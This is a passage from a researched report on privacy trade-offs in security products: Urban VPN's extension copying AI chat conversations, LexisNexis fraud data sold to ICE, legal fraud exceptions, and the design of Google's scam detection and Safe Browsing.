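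The feature had a plausible purpose, since people do paste things into chatbots that they later regret. In December 2025, however, the security company Koi published an analysis of the extension's code showing that it also contained a separate system for collecting conversations. When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of at least five other chatbots, the extension inserted a script written for that site. The script substituted its own versions of the browser functions that a web page uses to send and receive data, so every request and reply on the page passed through it. It extracted the user's prompts and the chatbot's answers, along with the time, a conversation identifier and the name of the AI model. Another part of the extension compressed this data and sent it to Urban VPN's servers. Encryption between the browser and the chatbot did not prevent the collection, because the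 script read the messages inside the browser.

Koi found no such code in versions before 5.5.0, which Urban VPN released on 9 July 2025 with the collection switched on. Browsers update extensions automatically. Chrome asks for approval again only if an update needs broader permissions, and an extension that checks every page for phishing will usually have those already. So without doing anything, people who had installed a VPN got software that recorded their chats. The Chrome Web Store page for *Urban VPN Proxy* listed five million users in April 2025, and Koi counted six million in December, so most of those affected had probably installed the extension before the update.

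Users could stop the collection only by uninstalling the extension. Disconnecting the VPN or switching off the AI warnings didn't stop it. Collecting conversations while the warnings were off is hard to reconcile with a protective purpose. Software can recognise an email address or phone number by its pattern on the user's own computer, so it can show a warning without copying the conversation to a server. The collection would therefore fail the necessity test.

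Koi found the same code in three other products from the same publisher: 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker. Together with Urban VPN, they had just over eight million users across the Chrome and Edge stores. The number of people whose chats were copied is probably lower, because some users will have installed more than one product and others never use a chatbot in their browser.

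Koi sells software that monitors browser extensions, and its post ends with an invitation to book a demo, so it benefits from alarm about extensions. But other researchers could check its technical claims, because it gave the version number, the method and the extensions' identifiers. It had weaker evidence for its claim that Urban VPN sold the conversations to advertisers. Koi saw data going to Urban VPN's servers but inferred what happened next from the company's privacy policy.

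### Three descriptions of the same data

Urban VPN described the collection in three places, which users would have come across at different times.

| Where | When users saw it | What Urban VPN told them |
|---|---|---|
| Store listing | Before installing | "AI protection" checks prompts and replies. The extension handles "web history" and "website content", and the data is not sold to third parties "outside of the approved use cases" |
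| Consent screen | During setup | The extension processes "ChatAI communication" in order "to provide these protections" |
| Privacy policy | If they looked for it | The company collects prompts and replies, and discloses the prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" |

Only the privacy policy mentioned marketing. As with Onavo, the texts people were likely to read described the data collection as part of the protection. Koi adds that anyone who installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent screen, and that those who did see it could not accept the VPN without also accepting the collection of their chats.

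In March 2024, Urban VPN told users on its Chrome Web Store page that it shared their browsing data "with our affiliated companies and business partners for commercial use", in aggregated and anonymised form. By April 2025 the company had removed that passage.

According to the privacy policy, BiScience receives raw browsing data and turns it into "insights" that it shares with business partners. Urban VPN counts AI conversations as browsing data. It promises to filter out identifying details but concedes that it "cannot fully guarantee the removal of all sensitive or personal information". That admission is realistic, because someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute at work may identify themselves, and several colleagues who never installed Urban VPN, without typing a name.

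The final buyers of this data are mostly unknown. Moonlock's *VPN browser extensions caught spying on the users' AI chats* reports that BiScience's homepage lists Disney, Shell, Adidas, Amazon and Sony among its customers, but that doesn't show that any of them bought chat data.

Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol* describes a page on Urban VPN's website with instructions for users who want the company to "stop selling your data anonymously to 3rd parties". That wording undermines any argument by Urban VPN that the declaration in its store listing was literally true because BiScience is an affiliate and not a third party. Tom's Guide asked the company in 2026 why it collects and sells user data, and had received no reply by the time of publication.

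### What store review missed

Apple and Google can refuse or remove software that breaks their rules, and many users assume that a product listed in their stores has passed some inspection. Apple removed Onavo Protect in 2018 because Apple's rules forbade collecting information about a user's other apps for analytics. By then the app had been available in Australia for about two years.

Urban VPN Proxy carried a "Featured" badge, which Google says means that its staff have reviewed the extension and that it meets "a high standard of user experience and design". Seven of the eight store listings that Koi examined had the badge. Koi concludes that Google's reviewers either didn't examine the code that copied conversations, including those with Google's own Gemini, or saw it and didn't object. But Urban VPN Proxy already had its badge in April 2025, three months before the code was added, so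 the review that earned the badge could not have found the code. Google then left the badge in place for five months after the update. Because badges can remain through automatic updates, they may appear on software that the reviewers have never seen.

Google's rules forbid developers to transfer user data to data brokers, but they allow some transfers that are necessary for an extension's main purpose. In January 2025, an anonymous researcher quoted by The Hacker News said that BiScience and its partners "develop user-facing features that allegedly require access to browsing history" and then claim this exception. If the researcher is right, a protective feature can be worth building for the data access it justifies, even if nobody uses it. The privacy statement in the store listing doesn't prevent this, because the developer fills it in.

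After Koi published its findings, Microsoft said it was investigating, and Google did not immediately respond to The Hacker News. All four extensions were gone from the Chrome store by 18 December 2025 and from Microsoft's by 23 December. Neither Google nor Urban VPN explained the Chrome removal, but Koi's researcher noted that Google had withdrawn the badges the day before, which suggests that Google removed the extensions.

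Urban VPN Proxy returned to the Chrome Web Store in less than two months, in a version dated 12 January 2026. By March it had no badge, and its listing no longer mentioned AI protection. The company still declared that it did not sell data outside the approved uses. No lawsuit over the copied chats seems to have become public.

Other extensions have returned in a similar way. SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* describes an AI assistant with more than 300,000 installs that Google removed in January 2026 for stealing conversations and that later returned. TechRadar's *Malicious free VPN extension makes a comeback* reports that a free VPN reappeared in the store after two earlier versions had spied on more than nine million users. Developers lose some users and a good ranking when an extension is removed, but this doesn't seem to stop them from trying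 again.

### Protection as the price

Urban VPN now says that subscribers to its Premium version fund the free service. Gray (2026), in *Urban VPN Review 2026*, found that the installation terms treat a promise not to collect data as a Premium feature. The privacy policy describes the parent company as a data broker and permits the sale of identifiers, browsing activity and profiles based on them. It still lists chatbot prompts and replies among the data that business customers may receive in aggregated form. Establishing whether the current extension copies conversations would take another analysis of the code.

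Free products face stronger pressure to reuse data than paid ones do, and on Android, Urban VPN makes the exchange of data for service unusually explicit. Free users get 100 megabytes a day, and they can lift the limit either by paying or by switching on a security feature called Safe Browsing, which sends the web addresses they visit, a persistent device identifier, their approximate location and the app they are using to Urban VPN's servers. In the Chrome extension, the protection filters are on from the first connection, and they process the addresses people visit and the advertisements they click.

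By September 2026, according to Gray, the extension had seven million Chrome users, a million more than when Koi published its findings.

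## Fraud-prevention databases and their later buyers

Avast, Onavo and Urban VPN misled people who had chosen to install their products. Companies that check for fraud for banks and shops hold data on far more people, most of whom have never heard of them. Some of these companies also sell personal data to police forces, immigration authorities and insurers. Most of this trade is legal, partly because lawmakers in the United States and Europe have made special allowances for fraud prevention.

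### What happens when someone opens an account

When someone applies for a bank account on a phone, the bank may send a fraud-checking company the applicant's name, address, email address and phone number, along with technical details of the phone and perhaps a record of how the applicant types. The company compares these with records pooled from its other clients and returns a risk score. The bank then opens the account, asks for more proof or rejects the application. The bank pays for the check, and the applicant usually doesn't know about it.

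ThreatMetrix, which belongs to LexisNexis Risk Solutions, is one of the largest services of this kind. According to the company's *ThreatMetrix Processing Notice*, the service replaces nearly every identifier it receives, such as an account number, with a random string called a token. It then matches the tokens across clients and combines them into a single profile for each person. The profile covers logins, past transactions and the number of email addresses and phone numbers linked to the person's devices. An optional service records mouse movements and typing, and within 24 hours deletes the record of which keys were pressed. The company sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps most other data, and retains it as long as necessary to provide the service, prevent fraud or meet other "essential purposes".

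Tokens make the data less useful to a thief, but the bank can still identify the applicant because it knows whose details it sent.

Pooling data helps because a bank can't see what a fraudster does at other banks. If someone uses one phone to apply to 20 banks under 20 names, the vendor can link all 20 names to the phone, while each bank sees only one. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Enhance fraud protection whilst providing seamless and personalised experiences* puts the pool at more than 75 billion transactions a year and promises clients a verdict even on people they have never dealt with.

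Some invented numbers illustrate the benefit. Suppose one application in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the vendor flags any phone that has recently appeared under five or more names. Suppose this catches 30% of the fraudulent applications but also flags 0.1% of the honest ones, for example from people who share a device in a hostel. Out of a million applications, the vendor would flag 300 fraudulent and 999 honest ones. A flagged application is then about 230 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one, which no single bank could have worked out from its own records. But about three out of four flagged applicants are still honest, so refusing them all would do a lot of harm. LexisNexis Risk Solutions leaves that decision to its clients and doesn't recommend what to do with a score.

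### How LexisNexis assembled its databases

LexisNexis is best known for legal research, but its parent company, now called RELX, moved into personal data, largely by buying other firms. In 2004 it bought Seisint, the maker of Accurint, a search tool that gathers a person's addresses, phone numbers and other details from public and commercial records. In 2008 it bought ChoicePoint, which sold insurers the claims histories of their customers. In early 2018 it bought ThreatMetrix for more than $800 million. WatersTechnology's *LexisNexis Enhances Digital Identity Offering for KYC* explains that RELX wanted to combine ThreatMetrix's records of people's online identities with its own records of their offline identities.

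Each kind of data has its own buyers. The Intercept (2021) reports that banks and insurers use LexisNexis data to flag people with a history of fraud, and that the company advertises 10,000 data points on hundreds of millions of people. Government agencies can also buy a version of the fraud network. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *ThreatMetrix® for Government* offers to help them keep out fraudsters and bots by "merging offline and online data", and mentions 1.4 billion recognised users.

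Insurers use the data to decide whom to cover, and mistakes in it can harm customers. Testimony to the Maine Legislature describes a salesperson questioning a customer about an earlier loss in Florida. LexisNexis had recorded the loss as water damage unrelated to weather, but the customer's insurer had described it as wind damage. This customer at least learned the source of the information by asking the salesperson.

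### Immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has become the most controversial buyer. According to The Intercept, LexisNexis signed a $16.8 million contract with the agency in 2021, less than two years after saying it was "not working with them to build data infrastructure to assist their efforts". The contract gave ICE access to the company's Accurint database. According to LawNext's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE, Part 1* (2026), the contract was worth $22.1 million over five years and came to include live jail booking records.

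The Intercept (2022) quotes an internal email in which an ICE official wrote that Accurint "should be widely utilized" to find, arrest and remove noncitizens. *LexisNexis Is Selling Your Personal Data to ICE* (The Intercept, 2023) describes a contract document under which LexisNexis would also help ICE target people who had not committed any crime but might. EPIC (2023), a US privacy organisation, counted more than 1.2 million ICE searches in seven months of 2021, or about 5,700 a day. If ICE searched at that rate throughout the contract, it paid roughly $2 a search. The price is probably so low because other customers share the cost of maintaining the database.

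ICE bought the jail records from LexisNexis partly because some local governments had stopped sharing them, according to agency contracting documents that LawNext quotes. So when a city declines to help with deportations, ICE can still buy much of the same information from a company.

Officials in Cook County, Illinois, discovered that data their agencies had given LexisNexis for credit checks was available to ICE, even though a county ordinance restricted cooperation with ICE. LawNext takes this from research by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against such contracts. If the account is accurate, it is a clear case of function creep.

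The purchases also let ICE obtain records without a judge's approval. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police often need a warrant to demand records from a company. American courts have traditionally held that people cannot expect privacy in data they voluntarily gave to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine by requiring a warrant for historical records of a phone's location. But LawNext notes that courts have not settled whether buying commercial data in bulk counts as a search.

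LexisNexis's five-year contract ended in February 2026. 404 Media has since reported, in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, that ICE plans to pay for continued access so it can feed the data into a system made by Palantir, which builds data analysis software for governments.

### The exceptions for fraud and security

Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, an American bank must normally notify customers and let them opt out before it gives their personal data to an unaffiliated company. The Act waives both requirements when the bank shares data to protect the security of its records or to prevent "actual or potential fraud, unauthorized transactions, claims, or other liability". This exception makes it possible to pool customer data against fraud, since a fraudster would opt out. It is also broad, because Congress did not require the sharing to be necessary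 or specify whose fraud the data may help prevent.

Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1016.11 Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information*, a company that receives data through an exception may use it only for the activity that exception covers. It may comply with a valid subpoena, but it may not use the data for marketing. The restriction also binds affiliates, so a corporate group cannot avoid it by moving the data to a sister company.

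California's Consumer Privacy Act lets people have their data deleted and opt out of its sale. A business may refuse to delete data that it reasonably needs to guard against fraud or protect security, if the use is proportionate. The act also exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so it adds little protection for bank records. The state's Delete Act of 2023 lets people send one deletion request to every registered data broker. It has similar exceptions, but a broker that keeps data under one of them may use it only for the purpose that exception allows.

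Recital 47 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises processing that is "strictly necessary for the purposes of preventing fraud" as a legitimate interest of the company doing it. Recital 49 does the same for network and information security, such as blocking malicious code, if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not grant permission. The company must still weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it processes, and it can generally reuse the data only for a compatible purpose or with a new legal basis. ThreatMetrix relies on legitimate interests for its processing.

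European law therefore applies something like the proportionality test to fraud checks, and California's law includes parts of it. The American federal exception depends only on what the data is used for.

### What may cross from one product to another

The fraud network and Accurint belong to the same group. Whether a bank's fraud check could help ICE find someone depends on where each piece of data came from and which contract covers it.

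| Data | Permitted uses | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' data, shared to prevent fraud | Preventing fraud, including at other companies; answering a valid subpoena | Marketing and other unrelated purposes |
| ThreatMetrix profiles | Checking identity, preventing fraud and other crime, managing business risk, legal compliance, improving the service | Uses outside these purposes |
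| Records sold outside credit-reporting law | Checking identity, preventing fraud, locating people, collecting debts | Marketing; deciding on credit, insurance, jobs or tenancies |
| Phone-carrier data covered by LexisNexis's standard consent wording | Checking identity and preventing fraud | Everything else |
| Customers' search queries | Any lawful purpose of LexisNexis | Only what the law forbids |

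The third and fifth rows come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Master Terms & Conditions*, and the fourth from the company's *Supplemental Terms & Conditions*. The phone-carrier clause is the strictest, and it shows that a vendor can limit data to fraud prevention when a supplier insists.

The fifth row is more surprising because LexisNexis owns its customers' search queries and may use them for any lawful purpose, while customers must delete what they receive within 90 days unless they need it for legal records. A query may show that a particular person has just applied to a particular lender. If it contains bank data shared under the fraud exception, the federal limits on reuse should still apply. They don't apply to data from an ordinary shop, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers only financial institutions.

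ThreatMetrix may share profile data with affiliates and also receives data from them, but this doesn't prove that its data reaches other parts of the group. The ICE contracts that LawNext describes cover Accurint and jail records, not ThreatMetrix. The better-documented problem is that one company sells both fraud protection and tools for finding people, and draws on overlapping sources for them.

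Access to regulated data depends heavily on the purpose the user claims. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *GLBA Permissible Uses* explains that users choose a legal purpose from a menu, and the search includes data regulated by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act unless they choose "I Do Not Have a Permissible Use". According to LexisNexis' *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) Permissible Use Descriptions*, the menu in Accurint includes disclosure to law enforcement agencies and investigations "related to public safety", where other laws permit it. LexisNexis vets its customers, and the contract requires them to review their own searches every quarter, but the person whose record appears has no part in this process and will rarely learn of it.

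### A proposed rule and its withdrawal

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is stricter. Companies may sell a "consumer report" only for listed purposes such as lending, insurance and employment. People can see their files and dispute errors, and anyone who uses a report against them must tell them. Many data brokers argue that the act doesn't cover what they sell.

Much of the argument is about "credit headers", the names, addresses, Social Security numbers and other identifying details at the top of a credit report. Credit bureaus collect these from lenders and sell them separately, often to companies that cannot legally buy the full report. LawNext found a government document that lists credit bureaus among the sources for CLEAR, the Thomson Reuters product that competes with Accurint, while Thomson Reuters says that CLEAR contains no credit histories. These statements could both be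 true if the bureaus supply only headers.

In December 2024, the CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024) proposed to treat credit headers as consumer reports. It would also generally have required companies that sold data on people's credit history, debts or income to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. A bank could still have used the data to check for fraud when someone applied for an account or a loan.

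Trade associations objected that companies use headers to detect money laundering, prevent fraud in online shopping and find missing children, and that the rule would cause delays and raise costs. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory likewise warned in *CFPB Proposed FCRA Rulemaking Could Significantly Expand FCRA Coverage* that the rule would restrict data used for fraud prevention. The CFPB thought many of these predictions were exaggerated, because most such checks fit one of the listed purposes and companies could ask for written permission in other cases.

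The regulator also pointed out that headers help criminals. It cited reporting by 404 Media that people on the freelance marketplace Fiverr were offering to look up Social Security numbers for as little as $30, using a credit bureau's investigation tool. Some criminals had got access to header data by stealing the identities of former police officers. Criminals can use this data to pass the identity checks that it helps banks carry out.

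The proposal would have restricted ICE less than the agency's critics might have hoped. The 1970 act already lets credit bureaus give any government agency a person's name, current and former addresses, and employers. Agencies would have needed a subpoena, a court order or another listed purpose to get most other details. However, the CFPB also asked whether it should exempt governments from the header rule. The rule also would not have affected data that banks share directly under the fraud exception. The regulator confirmed that a company receiving such data may pass it on to others for the same purpose.

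The CFPB (2025) withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, under new leadership. It said that the rule no longer matched its interpretation of the act or its policy aims, and that commenters had questioned its legal authority. CDIA (2025), the credit-reporting industry's trade association, welcomed the decision. Consumer Reports' *CFPB withdraws proposed rule* warned that the withdrawal would leave people exposed to scams and identity theft. The regulator would have to start again with a new proposal. In April 2026, LawNext found that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on data brokers. The 1970 act still applies, but companies and regulators disagree about which sales it covers.

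### Would opt-outs help fraudsters?

The industry's main argument against opt-outs is that fraudsters would be the first to use them. A fraudster who could delete the link between his phone and 20 false names would look like a new customer to the next bank. Honest applicants would lose too, because banks tend to ask for more proof from people they know nothing about. Economists have used Apple's limit on app tracking to study how much fraud rises when companies lose data.

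This is a convincing argument against letting people leave the fraud pool, but it doesn't justify selling the same data for other purposes. A person's record could stay in the pool while the law barred the vendor from using it to find him for a debt collector or an immigration officer. That restriction wouldn't help a fraudster at the bank. European law also addresses the opt-out problem. People may object to processing based on legitimate interests, but the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The CFPB's proposal restricted what companies could use the data for instead of relying on opt-outs.

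Federal rules confine American bank data shared under the fraud-prevention exceptions to the purpose for which the bank shared it. Critics' claim that the exceptions set no effective limit on reuse is therefore wrong for this data if taken literally, but the rules are hard to enforce from outside. The purpose is whatever the user selects from a menu, the data may pass through several companies, and the people it describes seldom find out. Data that never came from a bank often has weaker protection or none.

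The term "fraud" is also broad. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026) describes a $10 million contract that ICE signed in June 2026 for data on taxpayer numbers, which many undocumented immigrants use to file their taxes. The contract's stated purpose is "fraud investigations". In 404 Media's *ICE Appears to Be Buying Immigrants’ Tax Identifiers from a Data Broker*, Senator Ron Wyden accuses the government of trying to get around a court order that had barred it from obtaining such information. 404 Media's *ICE to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 Million to Find ‘Voter Fraud’* reports a much larger planned purchase, which ICE says it needs to investigate voting and immigration fraud.

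Neither report shows that the data came from banks' fraud checks or that ICE relied on the exception in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. But the exception isn't expressly limited to fraud against banks, so an agency looking for immigration fraud could at least argue that the exception applies.

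## Google's scam and phishing warnings: on the phone and on the server

Fraud-checking companies pool personal data on their servers because a single bank sees too little. Google's scam and phishing warnings do a similar job for individual users, but the amount of data Google receives varies widely. A phone can analyse a whole conversation and send nothing. Chrome, Google's browser, can check a web address by sending a few bytes of a scrambled version of it. In other modes, the same products upload full web addresses or the text of messages.

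### Scam Detection for calls

The warning Majik saw came from Scam Detection, a feature of Google's phone app. On a Pixel 9 or later, Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on a phone, analyses the conversation. Older Pixels use smaller models. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the feature never runs during calls with the user's contacts. It is off by default because call audio is more fleeting than messages, which the phone stores anyway. That default fits what people expect of a phone call, but anyone who never finds the setting won't get the warnings.

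Sharma (2026) reported in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* that in December 2026 the feature was available on Pixels in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan. Singapore, Indonesia and Poland were recent additions. In *Scam Detection could be coming to Galaxy S27*, Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026) found code in a test version of Samsung's software suggesting that more Samsung models, including some older ones, would follow.

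Running the analysis on the phone limits who gets the protection. A Pixel 6 is enough in the United States, but Google requires a Pixel 9 or later in most other countries. A cloud filter could work on almost any phone with an internet connection, including cheap and old ones.

Outsiders can partly check Google's promise that the phone neither keeps nor sends any audio or transcript. With Android 17, Pixel owners can also confirm their phone is running an official build. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* describes the public ledger behind this check, which lists Google-signed apps and is append-only, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. The ledger should make it harder to slip a special version of an app onto one person's phone, but it doesn't reveal what the official version does.

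### Missing error rates

Google has not published the share of scam calls that Scam Detection catches or the share of legitimate calls it flags. It concedes on its help page that the feature is "not 100% accurate". In 2025 it reported that Gemini Nano had outperformed its other models in testing, but gave no figures. Google says Android catches more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total includes ordinary spam blocking and any false alarms.

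Google also cites evaluations by outside firms, including one it paid the security company Leviathan to do in February 2025. That evaluation compared four phones and considered only free features that were on by default, so it presumably excluded Scam Detection for calls, which was off by default. Lee and Farafonova (2026), in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, cite a more recent evaluation for their claim that Android has the highest level of built-in scam protection, but a phone could rank first and still miss many scams.

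Tests of other systems show that error rates can vary. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a research system, which its developers tested on 76 harmless conversations that began like scams. The system wrongly flagged five of them (6.6%; 95% confidence interval 2.8% to 14.5%). Innocent wrong-number chats caused the most false alarms. At that rate, someone who had 100 such conversations a year would get six or seven false warnings, though most calls from strangers look less like scams than these did.

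*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that a language model tuned to detect fraud did far worse, with a false-positive rate of 60.2% on text messages. It also found that scammers could cause commercial models to make errors just by adding swear words. So a model's purpose and its maker's reputation are poor guides to its accuracy.

Because of such errors, Vo and colleagues advise against blocking calls automatically based on a model's prediction, and Scam Detection only warns users. Google does end some calls automatically, but based on an identity check. When a caller claims to represent a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling and hangs up if it isn't (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*).

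The similar check for calls from contacts only displays a warning. Bradley (2026) explains in *Your Google Pixel Is Getting Smarter At Detecting Scam Calls* that if the silent confirmation from the contact's phone doesn't arrive, the recipient's phone queries that phone to check whether it is making a call. Sharma reports that this check flagged more than a million suspected fake calls between June and December 2026.

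Without error rates, outsiders can't judge how well Scam Detection passes the first step of the proportionality test, which is whether the measure works. The missing rates matter less here than they would for a cloud filter, because the user chose to switch the feature on and, if Google's description is accurate, a useless filter would cause some false alarms and use some battery power.

### Texts and notifications from other apps

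Google made different choices for written messages. Its *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone* describes a third version, which checks notifications from other companies' chat apps.

| | Calls | Google Messages | Chat notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | Off | On | On |
| What the phone analyses | Speech in calls that might be scams | Conversations with people outside the user's contacts | New-message notifications from supported apps |
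| What Google receives | Nothing | The sender's details and recent messages, if the user reports the sender | The text of a flagged message, if the user chooses to share it |

All three run on the phone. Reports from Google Messages also go to phone carriers, which can use them to stop the same scammer from reaching other people. The sender has not agreed to this, and some reported senders will be innocent. Still, the recipient could always have shown the messages to someone else, and a report is sent only if the recipient decides to send it.

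The notification check has the widest reach. An app that encrypts messages in transit has to decrypt them to display them, so software on the phone can read a notification even when the app's maker could not read the message on its servers. The check was exclusive to Pixels until October 2026. Simons (2026) then reported in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* that Google was extending it to phones from eight other makers, including Xiaomi, Oppo and Motorola.

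Because this version is on by default, many people will have software checking their private chats without having chosen it. They can turn it off, and Google says the analysis runs in an isolated environment, but people who have never heard of the feature haven't accepted it.

### Checking a web address without sending it

Chrome's phishing warnings depend on Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous web addresses. Keeping the list on the user's device would be the most private option, and Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, calls it "a reasonable design", but a stored copy soon goes out of date. In March 2024 Google therefore switched Chrome's standard protection to a list on its own servers, which it can update as soon as anyone discovers a dangerous site. SC Magazine's *More robust Google Chrome Safe Browsing protections introduced* reports that Google expected the change to block 25%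 more phishing attempts.

Avast's software sent the company full web addresses. Google avoids this with a method based on hashing. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of bytes, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash. Nobody can calculate the text from its hash, but anyone who guesses the text can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the results.

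Suppose someone clicks a link to an invented address, parcel-fee.example/pay. Google's *Real Time Mode* and Google (2024) set out roughly these steps:

1. Chrome looks for the site in a stored list of sites that are probably safe. If the site is there, Chrome checks a stored list of threats and normally sends nothing.
2. If the site isn't there, Chrome hashes the address. The result is 32 bytes long.
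3. Chrome keeps the first four bytes, say 9f3a61c4, encrypts them and sends them to a relay server.
4. The relay removes information that could identify the user and forwards the encrypted bytes to Google.
5. Google decrypts them and returns the full hash of every dangerous address that begins with 9f3a61c4. Usually there are none.
6. Chrome compares the returned hashes with the full hash from step 2, and displays a warning only if all 32 bytes match.

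A four-byte prefix can take 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values. If the web had a trillion page addresses, a round number for illustration, an average of about 233 addresses would share each prefix (10¹² ÷ 2³²). Google couldn't tell from the prefix alone which of them the user was opening.

Because Chrome makes the final comparison, the lookup also doesn't reveal to the server whether the user was about to open a phishing page or a harmless page with the same prefix. If the list held ten million dangerous addresses, a random prefix would match one of them about 0.2% of the time. Google would then return the full hash, even though most of these matches would be coincidences.

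### What the relay adds

The method is less private than the figure of 233 suggests. Either a single page or a whole site can be dangerous, so the browser checks several versions of each address. For the parcel link, it would check the page itself and the whole site, parcel-fee.example/. The normal maximum is 30 prefixes per lookup, according to a copy of Google's technical documentation published by Debian, which distributes a free operating system.

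There are far fewer sites than pages. If there were 300 million sites, again an invented number, each prefix would match only 0.07 sites on average, and there would be a 93% chance that no other site had the same prefix as parcel-fee.example/. Someone with a list of all sites, which Google has because it runs a search engine, could hash them all, find the match and usually identify the site. The second prefix would then almost certainly identify the page.

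Short prefixes therefore offer little protection against Google by themselves, and much depends on the relay, which the cloud company Fastly operates. Google explains that the relay receives users' internet addresses but can't read their requests, which Chrome has encrypted so that only Google can read them. Google doesn't receive the addresses. 9to5Google adds that the relay mixes requests from many Chrome users on the same connection. Google might work out that somebody opened the parcel page, but it would struggle to tell who it was or what else they had opened.

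Google designed Chrome's standard check so that the company can't link the lookups into browsing histories like the ones Avast sold. Those histories would have some value to Google because it earns most of its money from advertising, although it has many other ways to learn what people do online.

The arrangement works only if Fastly and Google don't combine what they know. Google calls the relay operator "non-colluding", which is a promise about how the two companies will behave. A government with power over both could order them to keep records and then match the times of the requests.

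Other apps can use Safe Browsing too, sometimes with less privacy. Their developers can choose not to use the relay, in which case Google receives the user's IP address together with the prefixes. They can also choose a lookup that sends Google the page's full web address. Two apps could therefore show users the same warning about the same page after sending Google very different data.

The prefix method does well on the necessity test. A list on the device is less intrusive, but by Google's estimate it stops fewer phishing attempts. Sending full addresses is more intrusive and wouldn't improve a list lookup. A security company that collects full addresses needs another reason, usually that it wants to find dangerous pages that aren't on the list yet.

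### What Enhanced Protection buys

Chrome's optional Enhanced Protection mode is meant to find such pages. According to Chrome's description, quoted in Educated Guesswork, the browser checks uncommon addresses with Google in real time and sends "a small sample of pages and suspicious downloads". Google can examine a page it receives for a copied bank logo or a form for entering a PIN, then add the page to the list that protects everyone else. Users who share more data therefore make the standard mode safer for those who share less, which is a positive privacy externality.

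Uncommon web addresses are also the most likely to reveal something private. Only a handful of people may know the link to a shared document or a booking, and the link may contain a name or an account number.

Bawa and Parakh (2025), in *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams*, write that Enhanced Protection keeps users "twice as safe" from phishing and other scams as the standard mode. They don't give the rates behind this comparison, which determine how much protection users get for sharing extra data. Halving the risk would spare a typical user one unblocked phishing page every four years if they met one every two years in standard mode, but only one every 40 years if they met one every 20. Many people would share their uncommon addresses for the first benefit but not the second.

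The comparison may also be skewed. If Google compared people who chose the enhanced mode with people who didn't, some of the difference could come from the first group being more careful online.

In 2025 Google added Gemini Nano, which runs on the device, to Enhanced Protection on desktop computers, initially to recognise fake technical support pages. Enhanced Protection is also the mode that sends Google the most data. In a product description, "on-device AI" refers only to where one model runs, so users can't tell from it what the rest of the product uploads.

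### Larger models on sealed servers

In October 2026 Google began offering a similarly named mode, Enhanced protection, in Google Messages. Li (2026), in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*, reported the start of the rollout on 23 October. Users have to switch it on. According to Pogorelec, it then uses larger Gemini models in Google's data centres to judge conversations with unknown senders. For unfamiliar links, it uses Gemini Nano on the phone together with current information from the web. Simons explains that this can catch sites too new to be on any list.

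A larger model is appealing because it is more accurate, but if it runs on an ordinary server, the provider could read the messages. To prevent this, Google built a system called Private AI Compute, which it says encrypts the data and processes it in a sealed space that nobody else can access, not even Google.

These systems generally depend on special hardware that hides the contents of the server's memory from the company running it. Before a phone sends any data, the hardware must provide a signed statement identifying the software it is running. The phone sends the data only if that software is on an approved list. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, follows the same principle. Apple publishes the server software so outside researchers can inspect it.

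Sealed hardware falls between analysis on the phone and an ordinary cloud service. If the seal holds and the software stores nothing, it leaves no log, as on the phone. A provider could also add the masking that Wang and colleagues tested, so the sealed server never receives names or account numbers.

Users still have to trust more people than when the analysis stays on the phone. A hardware flaw could expose their data, and they can't monitor a data centre's connections the way a researcher can monitor a phone's. The hardware also ensures only that approved software is running. If the company approved a version that reported certain conversations to the police, the hardware would run that too.

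### The 2024 dispute

Google first demonstrated call scanning in May 2024, and security researchers argued about it almost immediately. Lomas (2024) collected the main objections in *Google's call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn*. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, called the feature "incredibly dangerous". She argued that it was a short step from detecting scams to detecting people seeking reproductive care or blowing the whistle on technology companies they worked for. Michael Veale, who teaches technology law at University College London, expected regulators and legislators to want to use the scanning for other purposes.

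Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described how scanning could become compulsory. A phone could use a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had scanned a message without revealing the message. Green predicted that service providers would one day refuse to deliver messages without such a proof, which would shut out independent apps that didn't scan. He thought the technology would be efficient enough within a decade.

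Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy researcher, welcomed the scam warnings but pointed out that software that can display a warning could also block a conversation or report it.

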